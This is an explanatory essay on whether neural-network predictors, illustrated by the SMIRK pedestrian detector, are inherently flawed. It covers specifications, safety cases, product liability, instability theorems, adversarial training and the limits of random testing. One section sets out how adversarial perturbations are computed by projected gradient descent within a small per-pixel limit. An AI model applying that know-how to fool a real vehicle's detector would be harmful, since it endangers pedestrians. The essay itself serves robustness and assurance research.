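# Whether neural-network predictors are inherently flawed, and what that means for safety assurance and liability

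## What neural-network predictors are, and what safety assurance and liability ask of them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, mostly weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Engineers use trained networks as predictors, which map an input, such as a camera image, to an output, such as a label, a forecast or the next word of a text. These predictors make mistakes that are hard to foresee and hard to find by testing. Some mathematicians and safety engineers hold that such mistakes are built into the technology. Others answer that every predictor errs, human drivers included, and that safety should be judged by measuring the complete system. The dispute affects regulators, who must decide whether to approve machines that contain predictors, and courts, which must decide who pays when such a machine hurts somebody.

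The example used throughout is a pedestrian detector in a driverless car. The detector receives an image from a forward-facing camera and reports whether it shows a pedestrian, and where; other software then decides whether to brake. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a system that uses such a detector to brake a simulated car for pedestrians. Its developers were unusually open, releasing the system together with the evidence for its safety. SMIRK assists a human driver rather than replacing one, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle, but its detector does the same job as one in a driverless car.

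### From pixels to a prediction

SMIRK's camera produces images 752 pixels wide and 480 high. The network receives each image as a long list of numbers and processes it in layers, each made up of many small units. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

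Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. If the first pixel is bright (1.0) and the second dark (0.3), the total is 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, which is also the output. If the first is dark (0.2) and the second bright (0.9), the total is −1.0 and the output is zero. The unit crudely detects bright-to-dark edges. Units in later layers combine such outputs to respond to more complicated patterns. The ReLU step is essential because without it any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

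SMIRK's detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights and biases. It uses Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. A final function converts the result to a confidence between 0 and 1, and the developers chose to count anything above 0.448 as a pedestrian. The images with a confidence of exactly 0.448 form the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the answer changes.

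Training sets the weights. Each training example pairs an image with the correct answer, and a loss function turns the network's error on that example into a number. SMIRK uses cross-entropy: if a pedestrian is present and the network's confidence is p, the loss is −log p. A confidence of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The training program looks for weights θ that make the average loss over all n examples small:

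L(θ) = (1/n) × [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n]

It does so by gradient descent. The program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. SMIRK's developers ran through their training images ten times, using eight images per step. Because the program minimises the average loss, a rare kind of image has little influence on the final weights unless the developers add more images of that kind.

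### What a test score measures

A network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, so developers judge it on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training. On 139,526 held-out images, SMIRK's detector found 99.9% of the pedestrians, but it found only 78% in the 778 images where the pedestrian was just entering or leaving the camera's view. Those images are about 0.6% of the images with a pedestrian, but they account for 169 of the 191 misses. The overall figure barely reflects this weakness, because it would still have been 99.4% if the detector had missed all 778.

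A held-out score estimates how often a predictor errs on new inputs from the same source as the test data. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that the guarantee on this estimate is only statistical, and that even an accurate estimate may differ from the error rate when the car is in operation. The source of the data also matters. SMIRK's held-out pedestrian images came from 1,232 scripted walks by two computer-generated figures, captured at ten frames a second, so they contain far less information than the same number of independent images would.

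A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those used to train and test it. Its effects are hard to predict, as two experiments with simulated children illustrate. The training images for SMIRK's detector contained three adult figures and no child, yet the system detected 99.4% of children within 80 metres in a separate verification test. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) trained the same network design on a large public image collection and ran it in a different simulator, where it consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but an engineer who knew only each network's average accuracy could not have predicted either result.

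A test score also gives equal weight to errors that differ greatly in the harm they do. SMIRK's tests counted an error when the detector found a distant child but drew the box around the child inaccurately, even though braking would still have been the right response.

### Requirements, code and the word "pedestrian"

Safety engineering developed around software that people write. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual process. Engineers first identify hazards, which are circumstances that pose an unacceptable risk of harm. They use these to derive requirements, which state what the system must achieve in the world. They then write specifications, which define how the system and its components must behave, and finally the code. Reviewers check that the specification fulfils the requirements, that the code fulfils the specification,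 and that any code serving no requirement does no harm.

Part of the car's software fits this scheme well. SMIRK runs its detector whenever the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision. A reviewer can find the code that computes the time to collision and compares it with four seconds, and check whether it is right.

The detector itself does not fit ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard assumes that engineers have fully specified each component and can check each step of the design against its specification. The detector's developers did write requirements for it, for example that it identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%, but no reviewer can point to the particular weights, among 7.5 million, that fulfil a requirement. Salay and colleagues argue that using a training set in place of a specification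 breaks the standard's assumption, because a set of examples is necessarily incomplete.

The word "pedestrian" is also hard to define in terms a program can use. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, quotes a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes the omission, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", and following the definitions further never leads to a term that a programmer could test for in an image. Delseny and colleagues concede that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It matters more here because the word is so far removed from the pixels the program receives. The code that computes time to collision doesn't have this problem, since its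 inputs are already numbers.

Engineers can still write partial specifications. Salay and colleagues suggest requiring that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall, which would filter out some false alarms. SMIRK's requirements cover upright people and exclude anyone sitting or lying on the road. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) recommends combining the strongest available partial specification with written requirements for the data, and Delseny and colleagues conclude that the data set must count as part of the specification. SMIRK's data requirements, for instance, call for pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. This approach is more rigorous, but engineers must still show that the examples cover everything that matters.

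*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a newer idea, the perception contract, which specifies the outputs a predictor may give for each true state of the world. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, a contract might allow any estimate between 28 and 32 metres. Engineers can then reason about the braking software using the contract alone. They still need an independent way to know the true state, so the contract limits the detector's error but doesn't define what counts as a pedestrian. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this gap a persistent "specification bottleneck", with safety requirements scattered across regulations, incident reports and unstated human expectations.

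### The vocabulary of assurance

Three terms recur below. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is approved or designed to work. SMIRK's covers only a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a main claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its operating domain", into smaller claims until each rests on evidence such as a test result or a design review. Even for such a narrow domain, the safety case for SMIRK's detector draws on 34 items. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or authorised body that a product meets stated requirements.

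All three apply to systems, and a predictor is only one part of a system. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), a report on a 2024 seminar of safety and machine-learning experts, calls a safety metric for a learned component a contradiction, because safety is a property of whole systems and what a component has is performance.

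A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 supports this. An Uber test car struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the class changed it stopped using the record of her earlier movement. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it was designed to leave the response to the human operator, who was looking down. The road, the speed and the darkness were all within the operating domain Uber had set. The changing classifications may be a predictor's error, but people designed the rule for discarding past movement, the treatment of pedestrians, the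 reliance on the operator and the operating domain.

### The vocabulary of liability

Assurance takes place mostly before an accident. Liability law decides afterwards who must compensate the injured person, mainly through negligence or strict liability. Negligence makes people liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care, so the dispute is about what the developer knew, tested and decided. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness.

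In the United States, product liability law holds commercial sellers liable for harm that defective products cause. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of that law, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker was careful. A car that left the factory with a corrupted copy of the detector's weights would be an example. A design defect makes every unit of a product less safe than the law requires. A detector's tendency to miss children could be a design defect, because every car of the model carries the same weights. A product has a warning defect when its instructions or warnings are inadequate, such as when the manual omits that the system does not respond to people lying on the road.

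An injury does not by itself prove a defect because, as the torts text on Open Casebook notes, products that work exactly as they should can still hurt people. A later section sets out the legal tests for whether a missed pedestrian reveals a defect or only the ordinary performance of a fallible product. A product-defect claim also requires the court to accept that software is a product. Courts may be willing to do so. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a chatbot and a minor's suicide, the court ruled that the app could count as a product and let the design-defect claim proceed. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees promise in this approach because it examines the product itself rather than its developer's often opaque practices.

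### Four claims and three strengths

The charge that neural-network predictors are "inherently flawed" can mean at least four things.

Calling neural-network predictors inherently flawed can mean that some error is unavoidable. Delseny and colleagues list three sources of error in learning: the chosen family of functions may not include the right one, the training examples are only a sample, and the training procedure may stop short of the best weights. Larger networks, more data and better training can reduce these errors, but they don't help when the image lacks the necessary information, as when a distant figure in fog covers only a few pixels.

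It can also mean instability, where a very small change to an input can change the predictor's answer even though the correct answer stays the same. For example, an image of a pedestrian may lie so close to the decision boundary that a change no human would notice moves it to the other side. The next section explains theorems about when this must happen.

A third meaning is that tests miss the errors, so a detector can pass a very large test and still fail on inputs the test didn't include. The last is that nobody can say in advance what correct behaviour is, a problem known as the missing specification.

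Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a network trained to tell which of two numbers is larger has a complete specification but can still make mistakes, and a detector could be perfectly stable yet miss every child.

Each claim can also be stronger or weaker. The strongest version covers every possible network, whatever its size, data or training, and only a mathematical argument could establish it. A weaker version covers networks as engineers now train them. Experiments can support it, and a better training method could make it false. The weakest version is about current engineering practice. A remedy may exist, but developers do not apply it or cannot show that it has worked.

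Bennaceur and colleagues retrained the detector that missed children on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians. In normal weather, its collision rate in the scenes it had previously failed fell from 100% to zero. Retraining on only 50 examples of failures barely helped. The detector had therefore missed children because of how it was trained, not because it was a neural network. Bennaceur and colleagues still regard failure as inherent in learning from examples, and a complete specification in advance as unrealistic. Their result is consistent with this view, because fixing one error does not show that no others remain.

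Engineers and courts would respond differently to each strength of claim. If every possible network shares a flaw, engineers have to make the car safer by other means, such as a second sensor or a lower speed. If the flaw comes from present practice, it is fair to ask why the developer did not do better. The later sections test each of the four claims at all three strengths, starting with instability.

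## Why small changes to an input can reverse a prediction

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone has deliberately computed to make a predictor err. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. They altered photographs so slightly that people saw no difference, yet image classifiers changed their answers. Researchers have since found similar instabilities in networks for speech recognition, medical diagnosis and image reconstruction, according to Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*

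Computing a perturbation is much like training in reverse: the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to raise the loss. A standard method, projected gradient descent, starts with a small random change δ and repeats one step:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(slope of the loss at each pixel))

The slope shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the loss, and taking its sign keeps only the direction. α is the step size, and "clip" cuts each pixel's change back to an agreed limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255 when training networks. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, no pixel value moves by more than 8.

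Such small changes can have a large effect because a network adds up so many inputs. An image from the SMIRK system has 360,960 pixels. Suppose a unit gives each pixel a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 8/255, about 3% of the pixel's range, and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. The unit's total then rises by about 11, which could easily be enough to reverse the prediction.

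### A toy example

A predictor can also be unstable because it uses the wrong information. In an invented example, a network receives only two numbers about each image. One is a shape score, which is strong but noisy. The other is a faint signal that always matches the correct answer.

| Image | Shape score | Faint signal | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.001 | pedestrian |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.001 | pedestrian |
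| 3 | −0.1 | +0.001 | pedestrian |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.001 | no pedestrian |
| 5 | −0.9 | −0.001 | no pedestrian |

A network that reports a pedestrian whenever the shape score is positive gets four of the five images right, and no change smaller than 0.6 reverses any of those four answers. A network with a single unit that computes ReLU(1000 × faint signal) gets all five right, because the unit outputs 1 for every pedestrian and 0 otherwise. But lowering the faint signal by 0.002, from +0.001 to −0.001, makes this network stop reporting the pedestrian.

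In ordinary training, a network learns to rely on the faint signal because doing so gives a lower loss on the training examples. The loss includes no penalty for depending on very small values.

### Theorem 2.2

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about ReLU networks. The theorem covers tasks with a yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0, where each input is a list of two or more numbers between 0 and 1.

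An engineer fixes the size of the network in advance, with N₁, N₂, …, N_{L−1} units in its hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. The engineer then draws r training examples and s validation examples (held-out data) independently from the same source. Let q be any positive whole number and p any probability between 0 and 1. The theorem requires enough data to satisfy this condition, numbered (2.3) in the paper, in which C is a constant:

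r + s ≥ C × max{ p⁻³, [q × (N₁ + 1) × … × (N_{L−1} + 1)]^(3/2) }

For certain tasks and data sources, three statements then hold together with probability above 1 − p:

1. Some network of the fixed size gives the right answer on every training and validation example, and it also has the lowest possible loss.
2. For every network of that size, there is a perturbation that leads to wrong answers at q or more of the examples. The same perturbation works for all q, it alters at most two of the input's numbers, and it is smaller than a limit ε that can be as small as one likes.
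3. A network of another size gives the right answer on all the examples and at every point within a small distance of them.

If a network of the fixed size was right about those q examples before the perturbation, the perturbation reversed its answers. If it was already wrong about them, it may be stable but is inaccurate. Bastounis and colleagues therefore describe networks of fixed size as either inaccurate or unstable.

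Their proof uses data much like the toy example. The correct answer depends only on the input's first number, and it alternates between 0 and 1 over intervals that get narrower towards zero. In one version, the answer is 0 when the first number is between 1/2 and 1, 1 when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, 0 when it is between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on. The second number is a tiny value δ where the answer is 1, and zero where the answer is 0. Even a small network can use the second number to get every answer right.

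Subtracting δ erases that signal, so the network can use only the stripes. As the first number varies, the output of a ReLU network follows a line made of straight pieces. With one hidden layer of N₁ units, the line has at most N₁ + 1 pieces, because each unit switches on or off only once. Each piece can cross the threshold between 0 and 1 at most once, so if the data contain many more stripes than the network has pieces, some of its answers must be wrong. Extra layers can multiply the number of pieces, which is why the condition contains a product.

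The stable network avoids the problem by being large enough to follow the stripes. It ignores the second number and uses four ReLU units for each stripe where the answer is 1, so its size has to grow with the data.

### How far the theorem reaches

Bastounis and colleagues prove their result for uncountably many tasks and data sources, but these are all closely related. The tasks are versions of the same striped pattern, with one adjustable number that shifts the stripes. The data sources likewise differ in a number that sets where the examples lie. Nobody has shown that photographs of pedestrians have this structure.

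The proof first fixes the limit ε, then builds a data source with a signal faint enough that a change within that limit can erase it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an arbitrarily small change would reverse the answer of a detector trained on a given set of photographs.

The condition also requires a lot of data. For one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the product raised to the power 3/2 is about 3 × 10⁴. For ten such layers it is about 10⁴⁵, more examples than anyone could ever collect. These figures are calculated from the formula without the constant C and the number q. Including C raises the requirement much further, because the proof requires C to be at least about 4 million. The network with one hidden layer would then need more than 10¹¹ examples, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million. A sharper proof might work with a smaller constant.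 A network that doesn't meet the condition may still be unstable, but this theorem can't establish that.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that more training data can make instability worse. The minimum number of unstable examples that the theorem guarantees, q, grows with the data, but more slowly. With the network's size fixed, a thousand times more data allows q to be a hundred times larger, so the guaranteed share of unstable examples falls by a factor of ten. The true share could be higher.

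The guarantee for the stable network is weak as well. It covers changes up to (C × max(r, s)/p)⁻⁴, which for the network with one hidden layer is less than 10⁻⁶⁹. This limit is so small because the stripes become extremely narrow. The stable network withstands the loss of the faint signal, whatever its size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee stability against changes large enough for a camera to record.

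Some objections are weaker. SMIRK's detector uses Leaky ReLU, but Bastounis and colleagues note that their techniques extend to it. A different training procedure wouldn't help, because the second statement covers every network of the fixed size, however it was trained. A larger network could help, though. Developers fix the size for a single training run, but they can increase it when they have more data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good data, the most efficient policy is to increase network size and the amount of data at roughly the same rate.

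Bastounis and colleagues write that their theorem does not rule out solving the instability problem, but that a solution will require a change of method. This is a more careful claim than the phrase "universally unstable" in their abstract suggests. They also cite different mathematical arguments for instability, by Shafahi and colleagues and by Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, in which instability increases with the number of values in the input. Those arguments may be more relevant to images, which have hundreds of thousands of values, than a construction that needs only two values.

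### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

A companion theorem by Bastounis and colleagues concerns the gap between the existence of a stable and accurate network and the ability of a training program, even a better one, to compute it. The theorem is numbered 3.5 in the journal version and 3.4 in Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić's 2021 preprint.

The theorem assumes that a training program can obtain each training input to as many digits as it requests, but never exactly. For any such program, including one that makes random choices, there are training sets for which a network of the chosen size with nearly the lowest possible loss exists, but the program often fails to compute even that network's answers on the training examples. The probability of failure can be as close to 1/2 as one likes.

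The difficulty comes from limited precision. In the striped data, a network of fixed size can fit every example if the faint signal δ is slightly above zero, but no network of that size can if δ is exactly zero and there are enough stripes. A program that has read only zeros in the digits of δ cannot determine whether a later digit is nonzero, and the right output depends on whether one is.

This theorem needs less data than Theorem 2.2. It requires about 3,000 examples for a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, though about 3 × 10³⁰ for one with ten such layers. But the hard training sets are again specially built, and different programs may fail on different sets. The theorem also assumes inexact inputs, which suits scientific measurements better than ordinary camera images, whose pixel values are usually whole numbers that a computer stores exactly. It concerns networks of fixed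 size with a low loss, not the larger, stable network from Theorem 2.2. Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether an efficient program could compute stable and accurate networks of variable size.

Colbrook and colleagues prove a related result for image reconstruction, where a network must recover an image from incomplete measurements, as in an MRI scan. They show that for any whole number K greater than 2, there are well-behaved problems for which a network accurate to K digits exists, but no training program can produce such a network with a probability above 1/2. A program can produce a network accurate to K − 1 digits for these problems, though it may need arbitrarily many training examples. A limited number of examples is enough for K − 2 digits.

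Two kinds of network trained on problems of this type stopped at an error of about 0.003 when the target was below 0.001. How much this matters depends on K, because missing the first digit could spoil an image, while missing the sixth rarely would.

Colbrook and colleagues also identify conditions, often met in MRI, under which a program can compute networks that are both stable and accurate. They built such networks, called FIRENETs, and found that they withstood perturbations computed to do the most damage. The main condition is that very different images must not produce nearly the same measurements. If two such images do, any method that recovers both correctly must be unstable, because a tiny change in the measurements has to produce a very different image.

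Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. Colbrook and colleagues give a less trivial example, a network trained to reconstruct images made of ellipses. It was quite stable, but it almost entirely erased an added detail unlike anything in its training set, an error that could hide a tumour in a medical scan.

### What robust training has achieved

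The most common defence is adversarial training, which exposes the network to perturbed images while it learns. The training program lowers the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause, rather than the average loss on unaltered images:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over all examples of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of the loss on (image + δ) ]

For each batch of images, the program first runs the attack described above to find a damaging δ, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that with ten attack steps, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Generalist++* (2025) attributes developers' still limited use of adversarial training on large data sets to the computation it requires.

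In the toy example, adversarial training would lower or raise the faint signal by 0.002 before each adjustment. The signal would then be useless, so the network would have to use the shape score. It would become stable but get only four images right instead of five. Bastounis and colleagues likewise conclude from Theorem 2.2 that, for their tasks, adversarial training must reduce accuracy if it increases stability.

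Researchers measure how well a defence works by robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change every pixel up to a set limit. Early papers often overestimated it because they tested their defences against weak attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore applies the same set of four attacks, AutoAttack, to every network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) reports that AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication in almost every case. This figure is still an upper limit, because a better attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. Mathematical proofs of stability, covered in a later section, do not have this weakness.

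*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary networks. The table gives the most robust network in three of the rankings. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain very small images in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Test | Largest change per pixel | Best ordinary network, unaltered images | Most robust network, unaltered images | Most robust network, under attack |
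|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The leaderboard may understate what is possible, because its newest network dates from 2024 and it does not cover every large experiment. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang and colleagues trained a very large network on a web-scale collection of images and beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points. Robust training also helps systems that produce text. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), it raised the score of models that answer questions about attacked images from 0% to 60%.

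Part of the accuracy gap in the table arises because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. One robust ImageNet network beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, although some of Bunzel's baselines come from older training recipes. Better methods can reduce the loss. *Generalist++* describes a training method that raised one ImageNet network's accuracy on unaltered images from 64.0% to 65.5% while improving its robust accuracy by 0.9 points. These data do not support a fixed trade-off between accuracy and stability, but after years of work the most robust networks still make many more mistakes on unaltered images than the best ordinary networks.

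### Why robust accuracy may never reach 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether more computing power would close the gap on CIFAR-10. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial image data, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size, data quantity and image quality. The formulas helped them train a network with a robust accuracy of 73.7%, then a record. The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power. Reaching 90% with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available at the time.

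To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. They also had trouble classifying many of these images. Assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network got right, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had either left no clear object or produced a convincing picture of something else, such as what looked like a bird in an image labeled "horse" or "cat".

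Those 727 images are not examples of instability as defined here, because the correct answer did not stay the same. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and nobody tried to compute perturbations specifically to fool them. Still, the study gives good reason to think that some of the network's measured failures come from the test. Most are real, since the network also failed on 1,902 images that remained valid.

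A network can be stable under small changes and still draw its decision boundary in the wrong place. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet networks. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks disagreed, for example over whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two answers.

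Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to cause disagreement between it and another network, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The networks had to average 50%, because any answer a person chose matched one of the two, so the finding is that none of the four did noticeably better than its rivals. For a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures that would cause disagreement, so these figures do not estimate error rates on ordinary photographs. They do show that robust training leaves errors that a test of small perturbations would miss.

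### How inherent instability is

Bastounis and colleagues prove that on certain constructed tasks, with enough data, no network of a fixed size can be both accurate and stable (Theorem 2.2). They also prove that a stable and accurate network exists for each of these tasks, so it is false that every possible network must be unstable. Nobody has shown that the fixed-size limit applies to a pedestrian detector.

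The evidence is much better for the weaker claim, which is about networks as engineers now train them. On all three tests in the table, small changes to the pixels make even the most robust network misclassify many images that it would otherwise get right. Invalid test images explain only some of these failures, and on CIFAR-10, adding computing power alone is not a practical way to eliminate them.

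The weakest claim, that developers leave a remedy unused, is partly true. Adversarial training greatly reduces instability, so a developer who omits it has made a choice, though that choice can be reasonable. On 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the best ordinary network makes about 5 mistakes and the most robust one about 64. If a pedestrian detector involved a similar tradeoff, adversarial training would protect pedestrians against a rare attacker but make the detector miss more pedestrians when there is no attack.

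## Why random testing misses these instabilities

The simplest way to test a detector for instability is to add random noise to its images and see whether its outputs change. This requires no knowledge of the network, and the noise looks much like that of a camera sensor. But random noise reveals very few of the errors that an attacker can cause with computed perturbations.

In the previous section's example, an attacker raised a unit's total by about 11 by changing each of 360,960 pixels slightly in the direction of its weight. If a coin toss decides each pixel's direction instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.02. The attacker's changes are the same size per pixel but have about 600 times the effect. That factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image.

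### The share of random noise that crosses the boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They measure a perturbation by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all n numbers in the input. An image is a point in n-dimensional space. Suppose the decision boundary near it is flat and lies at a distance ε, so the shortest change that reverses the answer has length ε. A tester who doesn't know ε draws random changes of length up to δ, where δ is larger than ε. These changes fill a ball of radius δ around the image, and the chance of reversing the answer is the share of the ball that lies beyond the boundary.

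That share is a cap, like the piece that a straight cut takes off an orange. By Pythagoras, the flat face of the cap has radius √(δ² − ε²). The whole cap fits inside a half-ball with the same flat face. To see this, take any point in the cap, and let t be its distance from the image in the direction of the boundary and s its distance sideways. The point is inside the ball, so t² + s² ≤ δ², and it is beyond the boundary, so t ≥ ε. Its squared distance from the centre of the flat face is therefore

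(t − ε)² + s² ≤ δ² + ε² − 2tε ≤ δ² − ε²

The volume of an n-dimensional ball is proportional to its radius to the power n. The half-ball's share of the full ball, which is an upper limit on the cap's share, is

½ × (√(δ² − ε²) / δ)ⁿ = ½ × (1 − (ε/δ)²)^(n/2)

If the noise is up to five times the critical length, (ε/δ)² is 0.04. In two dimensions the limit is 0.48, so random testing could work well. A 32 × 32-pixel colour image has three numbers per pixel, so n = 3,072 and the limit falls to ½ × 0.96¹⁵³⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. A tester who tried a billion random changes a second would wait about a hundred billion years, on average, for one to reverse the answer.

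The shape of the noise makes little difference. Sutton and colleagues point out that in high dimensions, samples of other common kinds of noise also have nearly constant length, so they behave much like samples from a ball. How the noise scales matters more. The formula compares the total length of the noise with the distance to the boundary, but a camera with more pixels and the same noise in each pixel produces a longer perturbation, which offsets the effect of the extra dimensions. As dimensions are added, the probability therefore shrinks exponentially if the total length of the noise is a fixed multiple of ε, but not necessarily if the noise per pixel is fixed.

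### Experiments on photographs

Sutton and colleagues compared computed changes to real images with random ones. For CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs, they trained small networks, each to tell two categories apart, such as aeroplanes and cats. For every correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the loss rose fastest and tried 256 step lengths in that direction. They took the shortest step that reversed the answer as their estimate of ε. They then drew 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as that step, and counted the image if any of them reversed the answer. For ImageNet, they used 20,480 images and the ready-made networks ResNet50 and VGG19.

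| Test images | Numbers per image | Reversed by a computed change | Of those, reversed by any of 2,000 random changes: up to 2× as long | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

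The figures for traffic signs and CIFAR-10 are medians over several pairs of categories, and results varied a lot between pairs. At ten times the length, random changes reversed 11% of the vulnerable images for one pair of traffic signs and 82% for another. Random testing was generally much weaker than computed attacks, but how much weaker depended on the task.

The random changes also succeeded far more often than the formula allows. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 random changes at ten times the critical length would reverse the predictions for at most about 0.02% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images and 0.13% of the traffic signs, but they actually reversed 41% and 36%.

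One likely reason is that the attack overestimated ε. It searched in a single direction, and a shorter change may exist in another. The error wouldn't have to be large. For one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 longest random changes reversed the answer, as would happen with a flat boundary at about a third of the distance the attack found. For a picture of an aeroplane, only 4 of the 2,000 did, which a flat boundary at half the distance would explain. Real boundaries also bend, and one that curves around an image is close to it in many directions.

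The largest random changes are also not small. Pixel values in these images range from 0 to 1, but one random change to the cat picture moved a value by 1.83. Sutton and colleagues did not clip such values to the valid range before classifying the image, so some of these errors come from inputs no camera could produce.

Despite the gap, the formula correctly predicts the trend. ImageNet pictures contain about 50 times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures, and random changes reversed the networks' classifications of far fewer of them. Sutton and colleagues suggest the higher dimension may explain this, though the networks and tasks also differ.

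### Two kinds of stability

These results distinguish deterministic stability from probabilistic stability, which people easily confuse. A classifier is deterministically stable at an image, for changes up to a given length, if no such change alters its answer, so a single exception among infinitely many changes makes it unstable. It is probabilistically stable if a change drawn from a stated source of noise leaves the answer unchanged with at least a stated probability. In the flat-boundary example, the network is deterministically unstable for changes up to five times the critical length, yet a random one leaves its answer unchanged with probability at least 1 − 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

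There is a good argument that only the probability of an error matters when nobody is attacking the system. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary in benign surroundings, because safety engineers usually ask for a risk below an acceptable threshold, not a risk of zero. Zhao therefore links worst-case stability to security and probabilistic stability to safety. For example, a billion cars that each processed 30 images a second for a century would handle about 10²⁰ images. If the risk of a particular error were 3 × 10⁻²⁸ per image, the fleet would almost certainly never make it.

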